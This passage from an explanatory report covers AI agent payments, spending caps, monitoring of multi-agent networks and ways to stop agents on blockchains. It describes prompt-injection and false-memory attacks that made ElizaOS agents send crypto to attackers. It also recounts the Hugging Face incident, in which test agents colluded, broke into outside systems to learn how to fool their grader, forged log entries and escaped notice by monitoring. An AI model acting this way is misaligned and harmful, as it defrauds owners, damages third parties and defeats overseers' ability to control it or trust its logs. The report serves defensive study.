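A Cart Mandate signed by the user is strong evidence that the user agreed to a particular purchase. An Intent Mandate is weaker evidence because it only proves that the user set conditions. If the importer signed for "accurate Portuguese translations at up to $1 each", someone still has to decide whether a bad translation at $0.90 was within the mandate. A malicious web page could also steer the agent towards a dishonest seller without breaking any conditions.

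Mandates would help settle later disputes over who must pay, but they don't block a payment unless a wallet, seller or bank refuses to proceed without a mandate. They also prove very little if the agent can use the user's signing key.

### How much agents really pay

Nothing on a blockchain marks a transfer as an x402 payment, because web servers exchange the 402 code off-chain. Anyone counting these payments therefore needs a rule for recognising them, and different rules give very different totals.

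Ling and colleagues counted authorised transfers of the stablecoin USDC that one of 30 known facilitators had submitted. Hodge counted everything that passed through known facilitators on three blockchains. Two press reports, BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* and the Turkish site Haberler's *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, give the figure from Chainalysis' *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. That figure covers only Base and counts payments, not dollars or users. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment of the same technical form.

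| Count | Blockchains and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Chainalysis | Base, May 2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | Not part of the count |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
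| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

Bitquery's total is much larger because almost all of the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Ling and colleagues show the same effect on Base. Without the list of facilitators, their count would have risen by less than 3%, to 140.3 million, but the value would have jumped to $772 million.

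The number of blockchains covered explains much of the difference between the Hodge and Chainalysis counts, but not why Ling and colleagues found almost as many payments on Base by June as Chainalysis found by September, with an earlier starting date. Those two counts must rest on different rules or different lists of facilitators. The 432,913 payments on Base that Shen and colleagues counted are evidently only a small part of this traffic. By the larger counts, payments far outnumber registered agents, so the number of payments doesn't suggest a thin market. The small sums involved and who receives them are better evidence that the market is thin.

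Figures for a single month are just as hard to compare. Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base Records Rising AI Agent Commerce* gives Base's own figure of 3.1 million transactions worth $1.2 million for the 30 days to 29 May 2026. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites 75 million transactions worth $24 million across the protocol for a "recent" 30 days. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adjusts the volume since launch down to $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions.

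None of these totals measures what AI agents buy, because an ordinary script can also make an x402 payment and leave the same record. Hodge first removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the original value.

Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The looser one accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining value (about $154,000), and those that passed the looser one accounted for 7.5% (about $1.9 million). Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price. They could also accept a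 script that happens to pay varying prices, so the range is a rough estimate.

Ling and colleagues looked instead at whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They found that 21.2% of the payments on Base, carrying 54.1% of the value, were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated inside a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of wallets that had a common source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses. Some of those groups may be wallet companies with many genuine customers, so Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fake. They conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a listed service, and $20.3 million.

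Faking activity is cheap because the facilitator pays the transaction fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire payment count on Base would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. Yet Dune's *Agentic payments*, the guide to a public dataset, classifies such payments with "high" confidence as commerce between businesses. Anyone using that dataset to judge demand should first remove the circular flows.

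There are also few active sellers. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, 474 replied with a request for payment.

Chainalysis reports one sign of steadier use. Among wallets that had paid on at least two days, the share that received more money within 30 days of their first funding rose from 70.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These refills could come from real customers or from an operator circulating the same money through many wallets.

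### How an attacker gets past a limit

An attacker doesn't need an agent's private key if they can get the agent to sign with it. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade and pay on blockchains. ElizaOS keeps the private key away from the language model, and a separate component signs when the model requests a transfer.

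The researchers gave an agent a wallet and an account on the social network X, then replied to one of its posts with a request to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent sent it, first in test currency and then in real money on Ethereum. The amount was worth only a few dollars, but nothing in the system checked whether the person asking had any right to it.

Putting tags around text from outside and instructing the model to treat it as data, not commands, stopped this attack. However, the defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer, apparently because the record of that transfer made the malicious request look normal.

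Planting false memories in the agent worked even better. ElizaOS stored conversations from all users and platforms in one database. On the chat service Discord, the researchers posted a message containing an invented conversation history and ending with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later requested a transfer, the agent sent the test currency to the attacker's address.

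Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and ran it on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Instructions planted in outside data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model. The researchers inserted the false memories themselves, so the figure measures how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has access to the memory, not how often an attacker would gain that access. Telling the model to ask for confirmation before any transaction helped against blunt attacks but often failed against subtle ones.

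These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may resist much better. A shared memory with no reliable record of who wrote each entry would remain a weakness with any model.

Retraining gave the best result. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with attacks added and 3,000 ordinary tasks. Successful false-memory attacks fell from 103 out of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%), and the model became slightly better at its normal work. But the test used one-step tasks and the same general type of attack as the training. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 82%.

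All these attacks are more profitable when an agent has broader permissions than its task requires. Patlan and colleagues consider removing the agent's ability to send money, but think this would be impractical for people who want automated trading. The importer has an easier choice, because its agent only needs to pay twelve translators. If the wallet refused to pay any other address, both attacks would fail when the agent requested a signature. An attacker would then have to pose as a translator and get onto the approved list. The importer should also look for permissions that outlive a task, such as an allowance that lets a smart contract withdraw tokens at any time.

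### How a cap limits the loss

Suppose the importer runs 20 purchasing agents with a cap of $50 an hour each, and a fault makes all of them spend as fast as they can. If someone stops them after three hours, the loss is at most

20 × $50 × 3 = $3,000.

A joint cap of $200 an hour reduces this to $200 × 3 = $600. In general, for *n* agents with individual caps of *c* an hour and a joint cap of *C*, the loss over *T* hours is at most

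*T* × min(*nc*, *C*).

*T* runs until the payments stop. If an employee finds the fault after three hours but needs another hour to reach the person who can cancel the keys, the bound rises to $800. A cap that resets on the hour has a similar effect, because a fault that lasts from 12:59 to 15:59 spans four clock hours. A rolling cap, which adds up the previous 60 minutes, avoids this. The wallet should also count each payment when it signs the authorisation, since the facilitator may submit the authorisation later.

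The importer should keep both caps. If it kept only the joint cap, one hijacked agent could take the full $200 every hour and leave the other 19 with nothing to spend. Both caps together would limit that agent to at most $150 in three hours. The joint cap restricts normal business, since it allows an average of $10 an hour per agent, or 20 translations at $0.50.

At that price, losing $3,000 would take 6,000 separate payments, none of which would set off a bank alert for transfers above $1,000. Hodge warns that agents' payments are too small to reach nearly any value threshold, but numerous enough to exceed nearly every threshold for the number of payments. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were between $0.0001 and $0.10. But payments above $1 carried 95% of the value, according to Chainalysis data in TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis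 Data Shows* (2026). A limit of $1 per payment would therefore allow most purchases but block those that move most of the money, while the hourly cap would limit large numbers of small payments.

A joint cap needs one system to add up all the spending. A company-run payment service can do this across every agent, card and blockchain it handles. A smart contract can count only what leaves the accounts it controls, so an importer with accounts on three blockchains would have to divide the cap between them. The simplest alternative is to put no more in each account than the importer can afford to lose, but this sets no firm limit if the account refills automatically.

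### Enforcing the cap outside the agent

The results from ElizaOS show why a cap can't just be an instruction to the model. The model processes the owner's rules and the attacker's text together, and the attacker may get it to disregard the rules. A cap in the agent's own program is little better if the agent can edit that program or reach the payment service another way.

The component that signs should refuse any payment above the cap, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent must not hold a key that can raise the cap, add an approved address or open another account with the importer's money. If the agent asks for a higher cap, whoever decides should look at the payments rather than rely on the agent's summary. Alqithami also proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record", an auditable record of how a system applied its rules to a transaction. The importer could use these records to check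 that the refusals work.

Even a well-enforced cap only slows the loss. An attacker who stays within $200 an hour can take $4,800 a day until somebody notices.

Some serious harms involve little or no money. An agent can leak a confidential leaflet without spending anything, or send $1 to someone under sanctions. It can also do harm by signing something that moves no money. Patlan and colleagues' benchmark included attacks that changed an agent's vote in an organisation run through smart contracts, and a hijacked agent with the right key could give away its ERC-8004 identity, along with its ratings.

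Trading agents need a different limit, because exchanging $10,000 of ether for a worthless token may not count as spending. A cap on everything that leaves the account would cover such trades. The importer would also need to set a minimum acceptable price, because Alqithami notes that others can see pending transactions on a public blockchain and profit by trading ahead of them.

A cap also protects only the owner who sets it. If 10,000 importers used the same faulty agent software and each capped its loss at $600, they could still lose $6 million in total.

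## Watching a network of agents

If 10,000 importers run the same faulty agent software, each one sees only its own small loss. Someone has to monitor many owners' agents to notice the pattern. This is much harder than monitoring one's own agents, because most of the evidence is in other people's private logs.

### Failures between agents

In its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, describes three ways for a group of agents to fail:

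- Miscoordination: agents share a goal but fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ.
- Collusion: agents cooperate in ways that harm others, for instance by keeping prices high.

Tests of single agents can miss all three. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives the example of a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have followed the agreed format, so an inspector looking at either one alone would find nothing wrong.

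Conflict can arise when agents misreport how badly they need something. Suppose a popular translator handles urgent orders first. An importer's agent that marks every order as urgent gets faster service until other importers' agents do the same, which makes the label useless.

Agents can collude without exchanging secret messages. Translation agents that can read one another's prices might each find that undercutting leads to a price war, and all settle at $0.60 instead of $0.50. Each agent's log would show only a sensible response to published prices, so an overseer would have to compare many sellers over time to see that they had stopped competing.

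The evidence is strongest for miscoordination. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which it accounted for about one in three failures of multi-agent systems. In another study, one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier mistakes. Both studies used teams of agents designed to work together, so they offer little guidance on agents that belong to strangers and have competing interests. Reid and colleagues rely on simulations for evidence of bad-faith bargaining. Their interviews with companies suggest that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another in mid-2026, so there is little practical experience to draw on.

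### Who can apply which controls

Reid and colleagues sort networks into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as an importer does with its own 20 purchasing agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow rules they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform, as in the consortium-run and company-run translation marketplaces. *Open environments* have no central authority, as in the marketplace on a public blockchain without an administrator. Participants there should distrust each other by default and verify every interaction.

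At each successive tier, an organisation can apply fewer of the controls by itself. The table shows how some of these controls apply to the translation marketplace.

| Control | Importer's own agents | Company or consortium marketplace | Public blockchain, no administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the meaning of terms such as "deadline" | The importer | The marketplace's rules | A voluntary standard, which sellers may ignore |
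| Test the agents together | The importer | All members, if the rules require it | Volunteers only |
| Restrict agents to monitored channels | The importer | The marketplace | Each owner, for its own agents |
| Label data with its origin at every handover | The importer | The marketplace, if it builds this into its systems | Every owner has to pass the labels on |
| Ask a person before irreversible actions | The importer | Each member, for its own agents | Each owner, for its own agents |

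The origin labels would be especially useful to an investigator. If a malicious instruction spread from a web page through five agents, the investigator could use the labels to trace it back to the page. But if one agent's owner removed the labels, nobody further along the chain could use them to trace the instruction to its source.

Reid and colleagues name four practices that become harder when several agents interact: tracing an outcome to whoever caused it, checking that each agent has a mandate, keeping activity visible to the people responsible, and evaluating the whole system. In the federated tier, each organisation's records normally cover only activity within that organisation. An importer's log, for example, stops when its agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent over A2A.

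A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. It might build a customer-service agent to talk to people and assume that the company governs the whole system. If a customer then uses their own agent, the company is dealing with software it does not control and cannot inspect. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options to weigh against cost and risk, but do not test them, so the framework is more useful for finding gaps in responsibility than for predicting which control will work.

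### What a public ledger shows

A public blockchain gives overseers some evidence that they can all see. The table follows a fifty-cent translation job, paid for with a stablecoin, from the seller's registration to the buyer's rating.

| Event | What anyone can read on the blockchain | What remains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The translation agent registers | Its number, its owner's address, its payment wallet and the date | Usually the owner's name and the model in use |
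| The purchasing agent looks it up | Nothing | Perhaps a record at the search website |
| The agents agree on a price | Nothing | Messages in both operators' logs |
| The purchasing agent decides to buy | Nothing | The model's written reasoning, if the operator keeps it |
| The purchasing agent pays | Two addresses, the amount and the time | What the payment was for and who approved it |
| The translation agent consults a terminology database | Nothing | The logs of the agent and the database |
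| The translation agent delivers | Nothing | The text, held by buyer and seller |
| The purchasing agent leaves feedback | The score, its labels and the reviewer's address | Usually any proof that the reviewer was a customer |

An overseer can see that money moved and that somebody left a rating, but almost nothing of the work. A $0.50 payment for a translation looks the same as one for a stolen customer list. If the agents settle by card or work for free, the overseer can't even see a payment.

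The public record still has the great advantage that anyone can examine it without permission. Xiong and colleagues could look for Sybil reviewers, and Ling and colleagues could trace circular payments, across all the agents at once and without asking a marketplace for data. A company that ran the marketplace would know far more about each job, including the customer's name and perhaps the messages, but it could refuse to share this with outsiders.

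However, this openness leaves importers with less privacy. If their agents moved to the privacy-aware blockchains that Allen and colleagues mention, overseers would be unable to see much of what they see now, unless the design let them request access.

### Fingerprints of private logs

An operator can keep its logs private and still make later changes to them detectable, using the same kind of digital fingerprint, or hash, that identifies a program in an enclave:

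1. At 2 p.m., the translation agent's operator closes the log for the past hour, adds a long random number and computes the hash of the whole file.
2. It posts the hash to a blockchain, which records the time. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, and the random number stops outsiders from guessing a short log and checking the guess.
3. Three weeks later, an importer complains that the agent leaked a leaflet. An investigator asks for the log and the random number.
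4. The investigator computes the hash again. If it matches the one on the blockchain, the file is the same to the last character. If anyone has changed a single digit, it won't match.

An operator with thousands of agents can combine their hashes into one and post only that. If posting a hash cost as much as posting feedback on Base, about $0.0027, posting one every hour would cost around $24 a year.

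A match proves that the file existed by 2 p.m. and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the file's entries are true, because the operator could have written a false one at 1:30. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for oracles, the services that bring outside information to a blockchain. An oracle can show which website a weather report came from, but not whether the report is correct.

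A matching hash also does not prove that the log is complete. The operator may have left out the leak, or the logging program may never have had access to the channel the agent used. An operator could also keep two versions of its log, post hashes of both and later produce the more flattering one. A rule that each agent may have only one numbered series of hashes would prevent this. If the operator deletes the log, nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

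If two agents each sign and fingerprint every message they exchange, comparing their logs would reveal a mismatch when one of them hides a message. The agents could still agree to omit a message, and neither log would show what the other agent did between messages. A separate program inside each agent should do the recording, and the agent should be unable to change that program or its files.

None of this strictly requires a blockchain. A company could send its hourly hash to an outside auditor or to all its customers.

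### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts describe how the agents organised themselves and why OpenAI took so long to notice. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and logs at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety research organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as theirs, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

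OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a software store that all the agents shared. Other agents replied, and within a few hours more than 50 were using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

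Wijk and colleagues found a surprising amount of organisation among the agents. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other, though they still sometimes quarrelled over shared resources. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task.

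According to Wijk and colleagues, the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### What monitoring caught and missed

OpenAI had several warnings, as its two accounts show.

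| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
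| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The last alert came eleven days after the message board reappeared and six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

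The earlier warnings suggest that detection was only part of the problem. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a message board, yet let the test continue. The tools had picked up technical symptoms, but people still had to recognise that agents were acting as a group and decide that this was serious.

OpenAI also has automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is the company's own estimate, made after the event. The independent investigation's scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

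Wijk and colleagues found that agents had replaced the real result of a command with a false one in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent logs (7%). The cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Most logs were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been reset. A fingerprint of these logs would have preserved both the false entries and the gaps.

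OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Anyone designing a log should specify beforehand which record is authoritative and keep it where agents can't reach it.

The investigation shows how hard it is to read the records of a large group of agents. Many logs ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the investigators had six days on site. They left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed data and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their own agents had lied. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and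 could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What the incident implies for decentralised networks

The agents coordinated through an ordinary software store inside one company and did not need a blockchain. The published accounts describe no payments between them, so a public payment ledger would not have recorded any of their cooperation.

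The incident is therefore evidence that a central operator may not notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI owned the agents, could read their reasoning and controlled most of the computers involved, yet it overlooked the group for days. The incident also suggests that agents may use any shared place where they can write to communicate with each other. A public blockchain is such a place by design. OpenAI could erase the message board by rebuilding the store, and on 20 July it disabled 311 more storage areas that agents had used for messages. Nobody could erase messages from a public blockchain, but outsiders could read them unless the agents encrypted them.

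It is much less clear how often agents with different owners would combine in this way. Nearly all the agents in this incident ran one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. They also had reduced safeguards, and some could use far more computing effort than OpenAI's customers get. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Agents from competing firms might also have less reason to help each other. No similar test has compared a company-run network with a decentralised one, so the incident can't show in which of the two such behaviour would have been caught sooner.

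### Many agents, one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. If one company's customers all used agents built on the same model, a weakness in that model could affect them all at once.

But the shared model probably doesn't explain everything, because the agents were also influencing each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because its action would be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a "go" message. A few agents refused to take part. The 533 were already using the board, so they were hardly typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

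A simple calculation shows why tests of single agents can't detect this risk. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain error on a given day. On average, ten will make it, however similar they are. But if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures among *n* agents, each with a chance *p* of failing, is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

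If 1,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred, and their failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day is about 3, so a day with 50 failures would be extraordinary. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 45, and days with 50 or 100 failures would be fairly common. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in a hundred. Testing any single agent would show the same 1% error rate in all three cases.

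Agents can also cause trouble together without making any error. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, includes a fictional example set in 2028 in which a large internet provider fails and its customers' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, so the failure spreads. Something similar could happen on a small scale in the translation marketplace if thousands of purchasing agents switched to the same cheap translator within a minute. The translator would be overwhelmed even though each order was within its owner's limits.

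An overseer can reduce this risk only if it knows which agents are alike. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can't normally see which models its counterparties use unless shared rules require disclosure. The translation marketplace could require each owner to register its agent's model and version, and publish the share of agents that depend on each. It could also ask owners to install updates on different days, so that a faulty version would show up in a few agents first. Models from different companies share many mistakes, which limits the benefit of variety. Whoever runs the monitoring should at least avoid relying on the same model as most of the agents.

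### Who would watch a network without an operator

Several kinds of company already see part of such a network. A model provider can see requests from all the agents that use its model, whoever owns them, but not from agents that use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on their own machines. A hosting company can see how much computing an agent uses and which addresses it contacts, but an enclave may hide the rest. Analysis firms such as TRM Labs and Chainalysis can follow public payments. Each owner knows most about its own agents. To combine these views, companies that often compete would have to share confidential data.

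In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva note that no existing framework required AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents, or even enabled them to. They suggest neutral test environments, coordinated by the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes or the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Such tests could reveal problems before agents go into use, but someone would still have to watch the live network.

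The essay on Schneier's website explains why the market may not supply that service. Organisations will pay to protect themselves from agents, but no single organisation has much reason to pay to protect the whole system. Its author considers this a job for governments and found little public discussion of it among policymakers. The Australian government has since funded the work of Reid and colleagues. This is a start, but their work is a framework, and much more is needed to create a monitoring service.

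The seven trade associations could pay for a small body to monitor the translation marketplace. As a condition of entry, each owner would name a contact person, register its agent's model, keep logs for 90 days and post hourly fingerprints of them. The body would watch public payments for sudden surges and ask for private logs only when it had a specific reason, to avoid collecting every importer's confidential texts in one place. If the marketplace had no administrator, the body could still publish warnings, but nobody would have to join the scheme or heed them.

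Someone must also have a duty to respond to alerts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They can do this because one company runs all the agents. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 owners, a monitoring body would have had to contact each owner, or persuade the companies that hosted the agents and supplied their models to intervene.

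## Stopping an agent or a network of agents

When a monitoring body finds a dangerous agent, the obvious contact is the agent's operator, who can usually shut down the program and block the wallet. If the operator is unavailable, unknown or causing the problem, other people may still be able to cut off something the agent depends on.

The speed of an emergency intervention depends largely on how many people have to agree to it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 such interventions on blockchains, such as freezing a thief's account or pausing a lending service. Where a fixed set of key-holders could act, the median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks. The same powers apply to an AI agent's money, though the study isn't about agents.

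| Point of control | Who holds the power | How fast it works | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The provider, which can close the customer's account | Minutes, once staff decide | The wallet, and the agent too if it can switch models |
| Computer | The hosting company or the machine's owner | Minutes, once staff decide | The money, and any copies on other machines |
| Signing key | The owner or a wallet company, if the account lets them cancel the key or refuse to sign | From the next transaction | The program, and any allowances it has already given to other contracts |
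| Registry entry | A company can delete an entry in its own directory; on a public blockchain, search websites can only hide it | Minutes | The agent, and its business with customers who know its address |
| Stablecoin | The issuer | Under an hour in one recent large theft | Everything except those tokens |
| Currency exchange | The exchange, which can refuse to convert or pay out | As soon as it recognises the account | All activity on the blockchain |
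| Smart contract | Whoever the code names, if it includes a pause | Minutes to hours | Other contracts, including copies of the paused one |
| Whole blockchain | The operators of the computers that validate transactions | Quickly if a few operators can agree, weeks if a community has to vote | The agent's program, and its money on other blockchains |

The best way to stop an agent depends on the harm it is doing. Freezing its stablecoins won't stop it from leaking confidential leaflets, and cutting off its language model won't recover money it has already stolen. Taking away an agent's money may also stop it only temporarily. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that an agent that pays its own running costs stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it by sending it more money.

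### Whether anyone can freeze funds on a blockchain

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchains could put harmful agents beyond anyone's control. They point to four properties of the technology: users don't need a bank, nobody can alter the record, accounts carry no names, and smart contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other. In their view, these properties may make it impossible to prevent an agent's harmful actions or trace them back to it, and contracts that pay automatically could help it recruit accomplices.

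In one paper's example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money after someone shuts down the agent. The paper has no experiments, but this reasoning is sound for a contract with no off switch.

The issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds, and Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether do so. Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers have this power, but earlier in the same paper they write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", which is too broad.

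The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows where each statement applies. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) reports that about $2.7 billion of the money was frozen, while the attacker still held roughly $2.4 billion. Most of the money left Binance within about 20 minutes. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million of its tokens three minutes later. Tether itself claimed a larger and faster freeze, of over $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026).

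The $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Some of it had been stablecoins. Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* reports that the attackers exchanged about 325 million of Tether's tokens for ether on decentralised trading platforms. An agent could make the same exchange if it expected a freeze.

However, even ether can sometimes be frozen. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether from the theft. In April, after a theft from the service KelpDAO, the council had moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to a wallet the thief couldn't use, according to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. That took two days, and the council could do it only because the ether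 was on Arbitrum.

| Asset or contract | Can someone freeze it? |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin or ether in a private wallet on its own blockchain | Not without changing the rules of the whole blockchain |
| Ether on Arbitrum | Yes, the Security Council |
| Circle's and Tether's stablecoins | Yes, the issuer, even in a private wallet |
| Any coin in an account at an exchange or wallet company | Yes, the company that holds the keys |
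| A smart contract with a pause function | Yes, whoever the code names |
| A smart contract with no pause and no way to change it | Not without changing the rules of the whole blockchain |

Some blockchains also have a built-in freezing function. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found such functions active in 16 and easy to add in another 19. After a theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the blockchain Sui froze $162 million, and a vote backed by 90.9% of the stake approved its recovery.

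Marino and Juels's claim therefore applies much better to bitcoin and unchangeable contracts than to the money agents normally use. Agents overwhelmingly make x402 payments in stablecoins, so a few companies could freeze most of the money in that market. Tether can also compensate victims by reissuing tokens. By its own count, it has frozen more than 7 billion and returned about 1.2 billion this way.

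An agent that holds only ether may need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, and the exchange can refuse. Marino and Juels describe three ways around a refusal: exchanges with lax identity checks, suppliers that accept stablecoins directly, and mixing services such as Tornado Cash, which hide where coins came from.

### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

In 2016, Ethereum's community changed the blockchain to undo a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Investors had put in ether worth about $150 million. The contract paid out money before updating the investor's balance. On 17 June, an attacker exploited this fault by repeatedly requesting the same withdrawal, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth at least $50 million.

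The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave everyone else time to respond. Ethereum's developers wrote software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change took effect on 20 July on every computer whose owner had installed the software, and it left other people's ordinary transactions unchanged.

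Some users and miners (the people whose computers then validated transactions) refused to install the new software. They believed that a blockchain was valuable because nobody could change its record, and that investors had accepted the contract's code, including its faults. They kept using the old software, and the blockchain split in two. Investors got their ether back on the new version, which kept the name Ethereum, but the attacker kept the stolen coins on the old one, now called Ethereum Classic.

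Hu and Fangting emphasise that stopping a single contract took a disputed change to the entire network. The remedy also depended on the money staying where it was. If the attacker had already sold the ether to thousands of people, taking it back would have harmed innocent buyers. In December 2025, another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, used the same kind of change to recover $9.4 million after a theft. But that money was already frozen too, and the process still took about 30 days.

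No community is likely to change its record over the $2,000 that a thief collects with a translator's stolen key. Each change also makes the next request harder to refuse and gives users less reason to trust that the record will stay as it is.

### How a circuit breaker works

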